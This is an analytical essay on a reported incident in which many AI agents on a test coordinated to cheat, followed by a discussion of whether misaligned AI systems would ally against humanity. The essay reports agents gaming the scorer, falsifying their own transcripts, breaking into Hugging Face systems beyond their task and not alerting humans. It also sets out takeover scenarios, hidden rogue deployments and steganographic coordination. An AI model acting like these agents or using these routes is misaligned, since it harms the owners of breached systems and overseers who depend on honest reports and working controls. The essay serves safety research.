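About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived that had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and the new agent became the main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted one often passed parts of it on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

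The agents spent most of their effort trying to replace the impossible programs with easier ones, change the records of their own actions, and learn about the scorer or interfere with it. Dozens or hundreds of agents worked on each of these projects. In the process, they falsified parts of their own transcripts and broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 of the systems that process datasets and reached private files and credentials, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*.

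The agents also developed rules for working together. Shared resources had owners, who decided which agents could use them and when. Any agent could veto a risky plan or ask the others to hold off. Some agents set up personal mailboxes. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, agents began signing important messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages.

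These rules often worked, but not always. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. Another asked everyone to leave its files alone, but later found that somebody had overwritten them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 471* (2026) that AI systems coordinate better and much faster than humans. The incident is good evidence that they are faster, since few groups of 1,200 strangers could organise themselves in five days, but weaker evidence that they coordinate better, because the agents quarrelled and wasted days on the scorer.

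Being copies may have helped the agents coordinate. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents immediately understand messages that seemed too short to give the necessary context. They suggest that the agents already shared much of that context because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Karnofsky's argument depends on copies being able to coordinate, and this is some evidence that they do so more easily than strangers.

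### What a single agent could not have done

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached, even with a very long run. The clearest example is how the agents studied the scorer. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it can't observe what the scorer does next. In a group, one agent can submit while others wait for any information it has arranged to send them.

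Agents near the end of their budgets began trying this on 9 July. The first successful attempts revealed only that something had read the answer. On 11 July, after many failures and with technical help from several others, one agent sent back part of the command that ran the scorer. Later volunteers used this fragment to plan more precise experiments.

Such experiments could make a volunteer fail its own task, so the main coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to take part. One agent promised to run a risky experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it had nothing to lose and that the information would save "hundreds". The first agent's reasoning suggests that it went ahead.

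In a different experiment, an agent volunteered to run a test, announced what it was about to try, and sent no more messages. Within about ten minutes, other agents had warned everyone not to repeat the test. A lone agent that made the same mistake would have failed, but here the other agents learned what to avoid.

It is debatable how much the volunteers were giving up. Many had already seen a flag obtained by cheating, called themselves "poisoned", and believed that the scorer would therefore fail them whatever they did. One agent with a very large budget hesitated before deciding that its prospects were "already near zero". The agent that first proposed the scorer experiments withdrew from its own because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit to the group. Most volunteers therefore seem to have volunteered when they had little to lose. That can still be very useful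 to a large population, because at any given time it is likely to include some members in that position.

The group could also keep working after individual agents had stopped. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that, according to OpenAI's report, agents based on a different model found the old message board on 19 July. They built on the earlier work and replaced the test programs, which the first group had never done.

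Even so, Wijk and colleagues say they can't tell how difficult these milestones were, or how much of the coordination helped rather than distracted the agents. By 13 July the agents had not found a general way to get past the scorer they imagined. There is stronger evidence that the large group made it possible to run experiments one agent could not than that it did everything else efficiently.

### Why almost all of them joined

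The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the work on the scorer. Agents hoped to find records there of other systems taking ExploitGym, which might show how the scoring worked. They could already produce the answers by the time of the attack, though Platformer notes that until the August report people had assumed they wanted the answer key.

Early on 11 July, an agent reported a first way into Hugging Face's systems. The share of agents on the board taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%. The 90% figure covers 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of them took part only briefly. It is weak evidence of what a typical agent would have done, because most of these agents had already been looking for ways to cheat when they found the board. OpenAI had also started tens of thousands of agents, so even the 1,200 on the board were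 at most about 6% of the total.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or computers the group could share | 66 |
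| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nobody had time to check the classifications carefully, but the overall pattern is clear. The agents mainly wanted to pass a test, and a smaller number gave helping others as a reason for joining the attack. Helping was more common in their everyday behaviour. They shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks, and they rarely seemed to leave the common work to others.

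An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of this, but the investigation's terms did not allow them to pursue it. The cause matters because a developer might fairly easily change a habit that comes from training for teamwork, while a more general tendency to side with other AI systems would be much more worrying.

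Many agents knew the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Refusals were rare. One agent recognised another's activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept attacking but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked permission to email a dataset's owner for access, the agent that had found the first way into Hugging Face vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. The explainer website *The Hugging Face Incident* reports at least twenty transcripts in which an agent asked itself whether it should take part in the attack or in other cheating or hacking.

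In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered warning a human, and none did so. Some decided it wasn't their job. Others saw no easy way to contact a person and didn't look for one, and some reported their concerns to the message board instead.

This result is troubling for anyone who hopes that some member of a large AI conspiracy would expose it. If 700 people each had an independent 1% chance of going to the police, the chance that all of them stayed silent would be less than one in a thousand. But copies of one model don't decide independently, so adding more of them may do little to increase the chance of a leak. Developers could at least give agents an obvious way to report a problem, which these agents seem to have lacked.

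### When the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents on the board stopped running at once. All eleven of the main coordinators that investigators identified had stopped by early that day. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, and the company locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know what ended the runs, but they think it was something outside the group, because the agents hadn't been discussing an approaching limit on their budgets.

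Losing the coordinators probably made the attack harder to continue, because they had been assigning agents to different parts of it. But many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment, and the attack had so far revealed little of use about the scorer, so the effect of losing the coordinators cannot be isolated. By 13 July another agent had become an important coordinator, and the remaining agents had turned back to OpenAI's systems. ITWeb reports that activity there continued until 19 July, when OpenAI began shutting the runs down.

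The group's greatest weakness was that it could not replace its members. It grew by attracting agents that OpenAI had started, including new batches on 10 and 11 July, and shrank when their runs ended. However well the agents cooperated, their number depended on OpenAI, which could stop supplying new ones.

### How far to trust the account

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report and allowed them only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their editing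 decisions.

The investigation covered an agreed period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the evidence dates from 7 July or later. It therefore leaves out the unauthorised message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the later break-in at OpenAI. The investigators also couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack, so they couldn't test how it would behave in other circumstances.

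OpenAI estimated that the transcripts from the investigators' first two visits covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. On the third visit, the company supplied a much fuller set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 of them to an agent in their collection or to a program it had written. Cotra later wrote that they had discovered only on the second-to-last day that the agents had tried to manipulate their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain falsified entries. The falsifications they found were obvious small tests, but they might have missed more skilful ones.

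The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. This was awkward because about 5% of the attacking agents were copies of the same model. The analysing copies made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, they failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the copies had lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. The numbers of agents and messages are probably close to right, but the detailed claims about motives are less certain.

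### Cotra's claim about takeover

Soon after the report came out, Cotra gave her personal view in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Six months earlier, cheating typically involved one agent changing a test or finding an answer file. Compared with that, she wrote, this incident felt like "more than 50%" of the way to a full AI takeover.

On 30 August, in reply to readers' questions, she explained that she had in mind a takeover that begins inside an AI company. Another jump of this size in the agents' scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness might lead them to try hard to keep a hidden rogue deployment running there. She expects leading agents to be capable of this first step within about six months, but that estimate does not cover the takeover itself. The agents might then bring newer models into the group and weaken the company's monitoring, while its employees handed them more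 and more work. Eventually governments and armed forces might depend on these systems, and the agents could seize power.

In October, ITWeb objected to calling the agents rogue. They earned no money, bought no computing power and didn't replicate, and somebody else paid for every machine they used. This is a good reason not to treat them as an independent population, but a weaker objection to Cotra's scenario, in which the company would keep paying for the agents' computers without realising what they were doing.

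Before the August report appeared, a reader of Redwood Research's blog questioned whether this incident was evidence for an eventual takeover. The reader accepted that an AI with one narrow aim can do serious harm. But these agents were trying to pass a test, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. An agent that cares only about its score has no obvious reason to want power once the test is over. Cotra agrees that the agents weren't trying very hard to hide, but thinks they easily could have if they had been worried about human investigators. Cotra may be right about their abilities, but that doesn't show that later agents will have a lasting goal that gives them a reason to hide.

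Others object that words such as "sacrifice" make the agents sound too human, as Dwarkesh Patel mentions in his interview with Cotra. The agents used that word themselves, but they learned to write from human text, so their use of it is weak evidence of what, if anything, they felt. Their actions are better evidence, since some ran experiments that ended their own runs and left useful information for the others. This would matter to a developer whatever the agents' inner lives are like.

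Cotra's percentage is harder to defend than her concern, because nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to takeover, and the remaining steps could be much harder than the ones these agents took. The agents cooperated for several days and left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read. A hidden group inside an AI company would have to avoid leaving such evidence for months while persuading each new model to join it.

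## Whether amoral AI systems would join forces against humanity

The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together for days to pass a test. A revolt against humanity would require AI systems to cooperate on something far larger and keep it secret from people who would shut them down if they found out. Amoral systems would have no scruples about harming people, but they would also have no loyalty to one another, so we can't tell from their amorality alone whose side they would take.

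The argument for an alliance needs five premises:

1. Many capable AI systems will have goals that conflict with what people want.
2. Each would get more of what it wants by sharing control with the other AI systems than by leaving people in charge.
3. The AI systems could agree to do this and trust one another to keep the agreement.
4. People couldn't offer any of them a better deal.
5. Nobody would find out in time to stop them.

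Both sides in the dispute mostly grant the conflict of goals for the sake of argument, and disagree about the rest.

### What an amoral agent would weigh

An amoral agent joins a plot if it expects to gain by joining. Suppose the plot succeeds with probability *s*. Success is worth *G* to the agent, failure costs it *C*, and it would get *R* from people by staying loyal or reporting the others. It joins if:

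*sG* − (1 − *s*)*C* > *R*

If *G* is 100, *C* is 10 and *R* is 20, to use made-up values, the agent joins only if the plot has more than a 27% chance of success. With the same goals, it would work reliably if the chance were 20% and rebel if it were 35%.

A revolt's chance of success depends partly on how many agents join, so each agent has to guess what the rest will do. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies an example from the economist Thomas Schelling to AI systems. A mob of twenty faces a man with six bullets. They could easily overpower him, but he may hold them off if they can't coordinate, because nobody wants to be among the first six. AI agents might likewise stay obedient for years even though all of them would gain from a revolt. They might then revolt quickly once each expected the others to join.

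Rewards for loyalty work well while a revolt looks hopeless, but they work badly once it looks likely to succeed. With the same made-up values and a 90% chance of success, joining the revolt is worth 89, so people would have to offer each agent almost everything it could hope to seize. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The children can pay informers from a chest of treasure, but only until the sociopaths are strong enough to take the chest.

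*If Anyone Builds It* adds that the temptation would be greatest when people were close to building a powerful AI they could trust, because the hostile AIs would then lose their last chance. This is a good reason not to rely on informers forever, but a weaker objection to using them early, when AI systems can't yet seize power and people have the most to learn from a report.

Agents that want power don't always fight for all of it. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to explore other ways groups of powerful agents reach stable arrangements. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly human-level AI.) The agents in these comparisons all have some power over one another, so the comparisons are reassuring only while people keep some power of their own.

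### How AI systems might reach an agreement

Some people hope to control AI systems by playing them off against each other, for example by having one supervise another. The forum post *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that this would fail even if the systems wanted entirely different things, and describes several ways they might reach an agreement.

One way AI systems could coordinate without communicating is to reason alike. Suppose somebody separately asks two identical copies whether they will join a plot, and gives both the same information. Each copy knows that the other is doing the same calculation and will reach the same answer, so either both join or both refuse. If both would do better by joining, both join.

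*A Common-Sense Case* extends this from copies to all very capable systems. Any situation has a best way to reason about it, so systems that keep improving their reasoning should become more alike. The post compares them to two suspects who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi without conferring. A third suspect, whom neither knows well, tells a different story and looks like the liar. People would be in the third suspect's position because they and the AI systems couldn't predict each other.

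The argument is strong for exact copies in identical situations, but it weakens quickly as the copies or their situations become less alike. Two copies with different tasks and different files in working memory aren't doing the same calculation, and systems from different companies have even less in common. Two chess masters may find the same best move, but one choosing it doesn't make the other play it. Even perfect reasoners can act differently if they want different things.

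The post addresses the possibility that a system might pretend to cooperate and then cheat. It argues that every other system would think of the same trick, so none could trust any other, and all would be better off giving the trick up. That explains why they would all want to be trustworthy, but people in the same position want this too and often fail.

AI systems might instead check each other's promises by reading each other's code. A person can't open somebody else's head to see whether he means what he says, but an AI is a file that another AI could inspect. *A Common-Sense Case* imagines that very capable systems would learn to write down their own goals exactly. They could then build a joint successor that pursued a weighted mixture of those goals, and give it everything they owned. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* describes a similar merger, in which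 AI systems combine their utility functions, the scores they give to possible outcomes. If one system had 70% of the power and another had 30%, the merged system might maximise:

*U* = 0.7*U*₁ + 0.3*U*₂

People couldn't join such a merger, because they don't know how to write down their own goals or check whether a machine shares them.

The goals of current models aren't much easier to discern than people's, because no one can yet read them reliably from a model's weights. One AI could run a copy of another in a simulation to see what it does, but the copy might recognise the test and behave well, as models sometimes do when people test them.

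If AI systems learned to read one another, people could use the same methods to find out which systems to trust. *A Common-Sense Case* argues that the AI systems would keep the methods to themselves. Much therefore depends on whether people or hostile AI systems develop these methods first, which is a strong reason for people to work on them now. The merger argument also concerns systems far more capable than the human-level copies in Karnofsky's essay.

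Copies of one model might cooperate without bargaining, since they start with the same goals. This is the simplest reason to expect cooperation, but it depends on what the goals are about. If every copy aims to make the world a certain way, they are natural allies. If each aims for a high score on its own task, they may compete despite having similar goals, as job applicants do. Similar training text and methods don't guarantee that models from different companies will cooperate either, since people have much more in common with each other and still go to war.

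### Whether the powerful can always shut out the weak

*A Common-Sense Case* relies mainly on ordinary negotiation, rather than on merging or reading code. Powerful parties often exploit weaker ones together even though they hate each other, and the post attributes this to how easily they can negotiate.

It imagines a member of a pre-industrial tribe who tries to play two colonising nations off against each other. He makes one a sensible offer of help against the other. But the two nations understand each other far better than he understands either, and they meet many times before his next appointment. The nation he approached hints at his offer to win a small concession. The other guesses what is happening and makes a better offer, and the two settle at his expense, though they like each other no more than before.

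AI systems could have a similar advantage over people because they can exchange thousands of messages while a person reads one. They might also use steganography, which means hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text.

A commenter on the post objects that real colonisers competed fiercely and rarely cooperated, while local peoples allied with one side or another. The post's author asks how often such alliances left colonised peoples better off. The commenter replies that the choice of ally mattered, without claiming that alliances generally helped. The Cherokee, for example, did much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. But the conquistadors fought one another and still won, which suggests that the author has the stronger argument. Quarrels among AI systems would protect people only if people stayed strong enough to be valuable allies.

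Developers already train some agents to work together. The 2026 post *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues that good and bad teamwork require much the same skills, so it would be hard to train agents for one without the other.

A commenter there thinks the distinction is clearer than this, because collusion is a secret agreement. On this view, a developer could train models to refuse secret agreements without first solving alignment as a whole, much as Anthropic trained its model Fable to refuse virology research. The rule seems worth trying, although it would not have covered most of what happened in July, because those agents made little effort to hide from people.

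### Why the allies might turn on each other

An AI that wanted to fill the universe with one thing would eventually have to fight any AI that wanted to fill it with something else. It would face new rivals every time a developer released a model, so it couldn't wait forever to act.

Suppose that there is only one AI at first, with a 1% chance of defeating humanity, and that this chance doubles every year. If it won, it would then have to fight any other AI systems that existed by then, and each system would be equally likely to win. If the number of AI systems grows by half every year, the first AI's overall chance after five years is 32% divided by 7.6, or about 4.2%, so it does better to wait. If the number triples every year, its overall chance after five years falls to 0.13%, so it does better to attack at once with its original 1% chance.

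These numbers are only illustrative, but they imply that a weak AI expecting stronger ones to replace it has more reason to act early than a strong AI does. People might then see a series of failed attacks before a successful one became possible. AI systems would also have reasons to report one another, or to help people defeat whichever one was ahead.

The best reply is that AI systems with incompatible goals can still have interests in common. Two such systems may both prefer an even chance of controlling everything to the certainty that people will replace them. Their interests would not be completely opposed, because losing to humanity would be a loss for both. A group of AIs might also share knowledge, grow stronger faster than new rivals appeared, and threaten any AI that refused to join.

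But by the same reasoning, either AI system could side with people against the other. Whether the two systems join forces therefore depends on whether they can make better deals with each other than either can with people, and the fact that their goals conflict isn't enough to determine that.

AI systems may also differ widely in their goals. They will work for different owners, and some may be fairly content with the world as it is. The commenter on *A Common-Sense Case* expects partly aligned systems to unite in support of human interests, while the misaligned ones form a coalition of convenience against them. He compares the two groups to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. This split seems plausible if developers manage to align at least some of their models. The prospect is less comforting if similar training methods make most of them misaligned in similar ways.

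Another reason for doubt is that AI systems may get better at coordinating only gradually, starting from today's models, which can't merge or verify one another's promises. In that case, people should see small conspiracies before large ones and have time to respond. AI systems may still coordinate only somewhat better than people do when people hand over a lot of control to them. A group that coordinates better than its neighbours doesn't usually overthrow the law. Large companies, for example, are much better organised than their customers but mostly still obey the courts.

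This view's weakness is that it assumes people will notice gradual change and act on it. Developers replace models in batches, so an improvement can reach every copy of a model on the same day. Coordination could therefore jump sharply within one company even if it grows smoothly overall over several years. Even so, the view gives a good reason to expect some warning, and to publish what happens when groups of agents misbehave.

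Engineers can also make plotting harder. Another commenter on *A Common-Sense Case* points out that much business software already answers each request and then erases its memory. An AI that ran like this might assess a hospital patient's treatment and, a moment later, the strength of a building, without knowing who had sent either request or whether anybody was watching. It would have little opportunity to plan a revolt. This design seems sensible for short, separate jobs, but it can't work for an agent that has to spend a month on a project, because such an agent needs notes, which other agents may be able to read.

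### Why a bargain with people might fail

If people could offer AI systems a good enough deal, they would have no reason to revolt. Goldstein examines this with a model that political scientists use to explain why most disputes don't end in war.

Two sides, A and B, compete for resources worth 1 in total. A war would destroy a fraction *d* of them and give the rest to the winner. If A has a probability *p* of winning, A expects *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting and B expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Together they expect only 1 − *d*, so peace leaves an extra *d* for them to share. Both prefer peace to war if A's share lies between:

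*p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

With an even chance of victory and a war that destroys 20%, any deal that gives A between 40% and 60% is better for both. (Goldstein's paper gives the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), but that is what B expects from war and not the most that B would concede.)

The two sides may fail to reach this deal if they disagree about who would win. If each side thinks it has a 60% chance, each demands at least 48%, and a deal is still possible. If each thinks it has a 70% chance, each demands at least 56%, and the demands total more than 100%. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between people and AI systems, because they have never fought a war, test scores don't translate into chances of victory, and either side might bluff. People who believe that AI can never be more than an obedient tool might put their own chance at 100% and see no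 reason to offer anything.

Even if both sides agree about the odds, a bargain can also fail because those odds are changing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the resources produce 1 unit a year for ten years. The AI systems have a 30% chance of winning a war now and will have an 80% chance from next year. War destroys a fifth of all output from then on.

If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 10, or 5.6 units. If people keep the peace, the AI systems might let them have all of the first year's unit. After that, the AI systems could get 64% by fighting, so people could expect to keep at most 36%. Their total would then be at most 1 + 9 × 0.36, or 4.24 units, so they would do better to attack at once. Both sides would do better than war under a ten-year deal that gave people 6 units and the AI systems 4, but nothing would make the AI systems keep to it after the first year.

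A deal between people and AI systems can change each side's odds of winning a conflict. AI systems become weaker if they accept an off switch and stronger if people let them improve themselves. Goldstein thinks compromise is unusually difficult in such cases, because even a small concession makes it harder for the side that made it to refuse the next one.

Goldstein also argues that a war between people and AI systems would be hard to limit. Human enemies often respect obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons, partly because both sides have similar things to lose. AI systems might have no cities or civilians, and their data centres might be inside human cities. In his numerical example, each side does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

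All this makes peace between people and AI systems look fragile, but AI systems may not do any better with one another. Their relative strength would also change with every new model, so a weaker system would have little reason to trust a stronger one to share the gains after they had defeated people. AI systems have more in common with each other than with people, which might make it easier for them to agree on limits. But it could be harder to punish an AI that breaks an agreement, because it can't be physically detained and may already have copied itself elsewhere.

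Goldstein doesn't think AI systems need to be united to start a war. Loosely organised ones might fight a guerrilla campaign inside a country, much as human rebels do. They could also learn to act together in stages, starting with strikes and shared research and later organising their own police and taxes. His remedies include slower growth in AI abilities, more varied designs, and ties between AI systems and particular countries. He would also let them own property and make contracts so that they have more to gain from peace, though this would also give them money that could pay for a revolt.

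### Whether law would protect people

Law might protect people even from AI systems that didn't care about them. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree needs the locals to respect his savings, whether or not they share his values. If many AI systems with different goals traded with one another, they would need property rules too. They might hesitate to rob people if that made their own property less secure.

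If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* replies that AI systems could settle their affairs without people, for example by building one successor to represent them all. The University of Oxford's lecture announcement *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024) adds that people need law because they have limited information, favour their friends and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these weaknesses would have less reason to value it. Well-developed property law also doesn't necessarily protect everyone, since many societies that had it allowed slavery and reliably protected owners' property while treating other people as part of it.

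AI systems would be safer if they obeyed the law even when it didn't suit them. O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose designing agents, especially those used in government, to refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for order them. An agent that reliably did this would no longer be amoral. But developers might find it easier to teach an agent a country's criminal law than everything that people value, and a plot to seize power would break many laws.

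### How many agents decide for themselves

Even if every member expected to gain from a plot, one informer could ruin it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of *N* agents independently has a 0.1% chance of informing. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.999^*N*

The chance that at least one agent informs is about 10% with 100 agents and 63% with 1,000, and informing is almost certain with 10,000. On these assumptions, a very large conspiracy would have almost no chance of succeeding.

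But if all the copies of one model always reach the same decision, the chance of a leak stays at 0.1% however many there are. The truth probably lies somewhere in between. Suppose that nine times out of ten a developer trains a model whose copies never inform, and that one time in ten it trains a model whose copies each have a 1% chance of informing. The average copy still has a 0.1% chance, but the results are very different:

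| Copies in the plot | Each decides independently | One model in ten might inform | All decide alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 10% | 0.1% |

In the middle case, going from 1,000 copies to 10,000 makes almost no difference, because the extra copies are of the same model. The outcome depends on the number of independent decision-makers, and a million copies might include only a few.

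Buying models from other developers would help only if those models made different choices. Suppose a plot needed copies of five models, each model's copies all decided alike, and each model had a 0.1% chance of reporting the plot. The chance that at least one model would report it would then be only 0.5%. Raising each model's chance to 20% would help far more, bringing the overall chance to 67%. Developers could try to do this by training models to report plots.

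Copies do have some independence, because they work on different tasks, see different information, and usually write with some randomness. The risk of a leak also grows with time. If a single decider had an independent 0.1% chance of informing each day, a plot that lasted a year would have a 31% chance of leaking. A slow takeover would therefore be riskier for the plotters than a quick one, unless they had made a final decision at the start about whether to inform.

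The calculation also assumes that somebody receives the report and believes it. A company with thousands of agents might get many false alarms and start to ignore them. Plotters would still risk being reported each time they tried to recruit an unfamiliar model, so they might prefer to keep the group small and use only copies whose behavior they could predict.

### One flaw in every copy

Having few independent decision-makers is dangerous even if AI systems never conspire, because copies that share a flaw can all do the same harmful thing at once. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that AI could cause a catastrophe without being hostile or conscious.

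Suppose 10,000 hospitals each use an AI to manage drug doses, and any given model has a 1% chance of containing a fault that would stop it working on a certain day. If every hospital has its own independently built model, about 100 of them will fail that day, almost always between 70 and 130, and their patients can go to hospitals nearby. If all the hospitals use one model, there is a 99% chance that none will fail and a 1% chance that all 10,000 will. The expected number of failures is 100 in both cases, but with a shared model there may be nowhere to send the patients.

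The flaw might be a mistaken belief about when to disobey an instruction, rather than a simple breakdown, and it might have no effect until news or a software update reaches every copy. An attacker who discovered a sentence that made one copy misbehave could send the same sentence to all of them. The result might look like a conspiracy from outside, and investigators could waste time looking for a leader.

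A flaw shared by every copy can be easier to fix than an alliance is to break up. People can find the flaw by testing one copy and then apply the same correction to the rest, whereas 10,000 different models might need 10,000 investigations. The copies would also have no plan for resisting the correction. But testers have to think of the situation that triggers the flaw in advance, and they are least likely to think of one that has never happened before.

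Using a greater variety of models would make a simultaneous failure less likely and give a conspiracy more potential informers. It would also increase the chance that at least one model was dangerous by itself. If each model independently had a 1% chance of being willing to help start a plague, a group of twenty would have an 18% chance of including at least one that was willing. Variety is a better defence against dangers that need many AI systems to act together than against those that need only one.

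Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against treating every severe failure as a step towards extinction. Even an unprecedented global disaster could leave many survivors who could rebuild. A shared flaw would become a permanent catastrophe only if the means of stopping the harm and recovering from it also failed. That is more likely if hospitals, power companies and emergency services all depend on the model that failed.

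## Experiments on cooperation among AI systems

Researchers can test some of the abilities and habits that AI systems would need for a revolt, though they can't stage one to see which side the systems would take. In 2025 and 2026, several teams put groups of agents into games, shared projects and online communities. Some groups colluded or made peace, while others sabotaged one another or couldn't agree on a number. The few teams that varied group size got conflicting results, which seem to come partly from differences in how much each agent had to read about the others.

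### Groups that could not agree

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents the simple task of agreeing on a number. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50 and had no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round it saw the others' numbers and reasons, proposed a number, and voted on whether to stop. A group succeeded if two-thirds voted to stop within 50 rounds and every agent then held the same number, which had to be one of the starting numbers.

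Only 41.6% of the groups succeeded, and most of the others ran out of time. The agents ran on two small models, and the success rate was 67.4% with Qwen3-14B and 15.8% with Qwen3-8B. Success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. That decline is mild for a task that requires unanimity, since a larger group has more members who can prevent it. If each agent had independently had the same chance of ending on the common number, a success rate of 46.6% with four agents would imply only about 5% with 16.

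The larger model's success rate also fell, from 75.4% to 59.1%, when the instructions mentioned that saboteurs might be present, although none were. AI systems plotting against people would have good reason to suspect informers, so suspicion might hinder them too. Adding even one real saboteur to eight honest agents did much more damage, mostly by preventing agreement and seldom by steering the group to an invalid number.

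*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) compares such failures with a classical theorem that *N* agents can reach agreement despite *B* saboteurs if *N* is at least 3*B* + 1. Sixteen agents should therefore tolerate five saboteurs, but groups of AI agents can fail with far fewer than the theorem permits. However, the theorem also guarantees that a reliable procedure exists, and capable agents could run it as ordinary software instead of talking until they agreed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already signing messages and assigning work, so small models playing a number game are a poor guide to what the best models can organise.

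### Why larger groups sometimes agree more easily

An older experiment found a group size above which agreement became practically impossible. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions at random. They then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it a list of all the other agents' opinions, and asked it to choose again.

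Most models followed the majority, and one formula described how strongly. If *m* is the majority's lead, so that a 60–40 split gives *m* = 0.2, the chance that an agent chooses the majority opinion is:

*P* = ½[tanh(*bm*) + 1]

The number *b* measures how strongly agents tend to follow the majority. With *b* at 3, an agent facing a 60–40 split joins the majority about 77% of the time, so the majority grows. With *b* at 1, it joins about 60% of the time, so the majority stays about the same size, and below 1 the majority shrinks. Chance makes complete agreement harder in a large group, so a group of *N* agents needs *b* to exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of *N* to reach it, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

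For most models, *b* fell as the group grew, while the value required for agreement rose. The two crossed at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, though De Marzo and colleagues ran the group of 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents only once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the required value at 1,000, the largest size tested. More capable models could generally agree in larger groups, and these models are all old now, so the limit for current ones may be much higher.

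The limit may also come from how the experiment presented information. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reanalysed the experiment and found that models recognised a 75–25 majority perfectly in a list of any length, but had trouble recognising narrow majorities in long lists. An agent that could always read the proportions correctly would have no critical group size. De Marzo and colleagues had reported that longer lists made little difference when models only counted, and attributed the effect to the social setting instead. If the reanalysis is right, showing each agent a running total might remove the limit.

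The word-matching experiment described earlier suggests the opposite. In that experiment, from *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), agents met in random pairs and remembered only their last few meetings. For one pair of words, small populations of GPT-4o agents settled on the same one of the two words in 63% of runs, rising to 72%, 98% and finally 100% as the population grew. Early chance results can decide the outcome in a small population, but they average out in a large one, so the model's slight biases determine which word wins.

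In De Marzo's experiment, the list each agent has to read grows with the group, whereas in Flint's an agent meets one partner at a time, however large the group is. This fits the view in *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) that group size often acts through factors such as monitoring and visibility, rather than on its own. If so, a developer who wanted to stop agents from coordinating would have more reason to control what they can see of one another than to control their number.

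The larger populations in Flint's study were also simulations. Flint and colleagues measured how likely a model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then used those probabilities to generate choices without running the model again. They checked the method against real agents and found close agreement. But the simulated agents can only choose between two words, so even ten thousand of them can't set up a message board or appoint a coordinator, as real agents did in July.

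Groups of agents can also agree on a wrong answer. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated up to 10,000 agents exchanging views on factual claims. Populations of four of the eight models confidently adopted false claims, and how the agents were connected did not explain the result. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found 2,677 records of group work in which the agents made their decision in a flawed way. In 1,913 of them, the agents settled on an answer too early, often because the others seemed to agree.

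### Roles that nobody assigned

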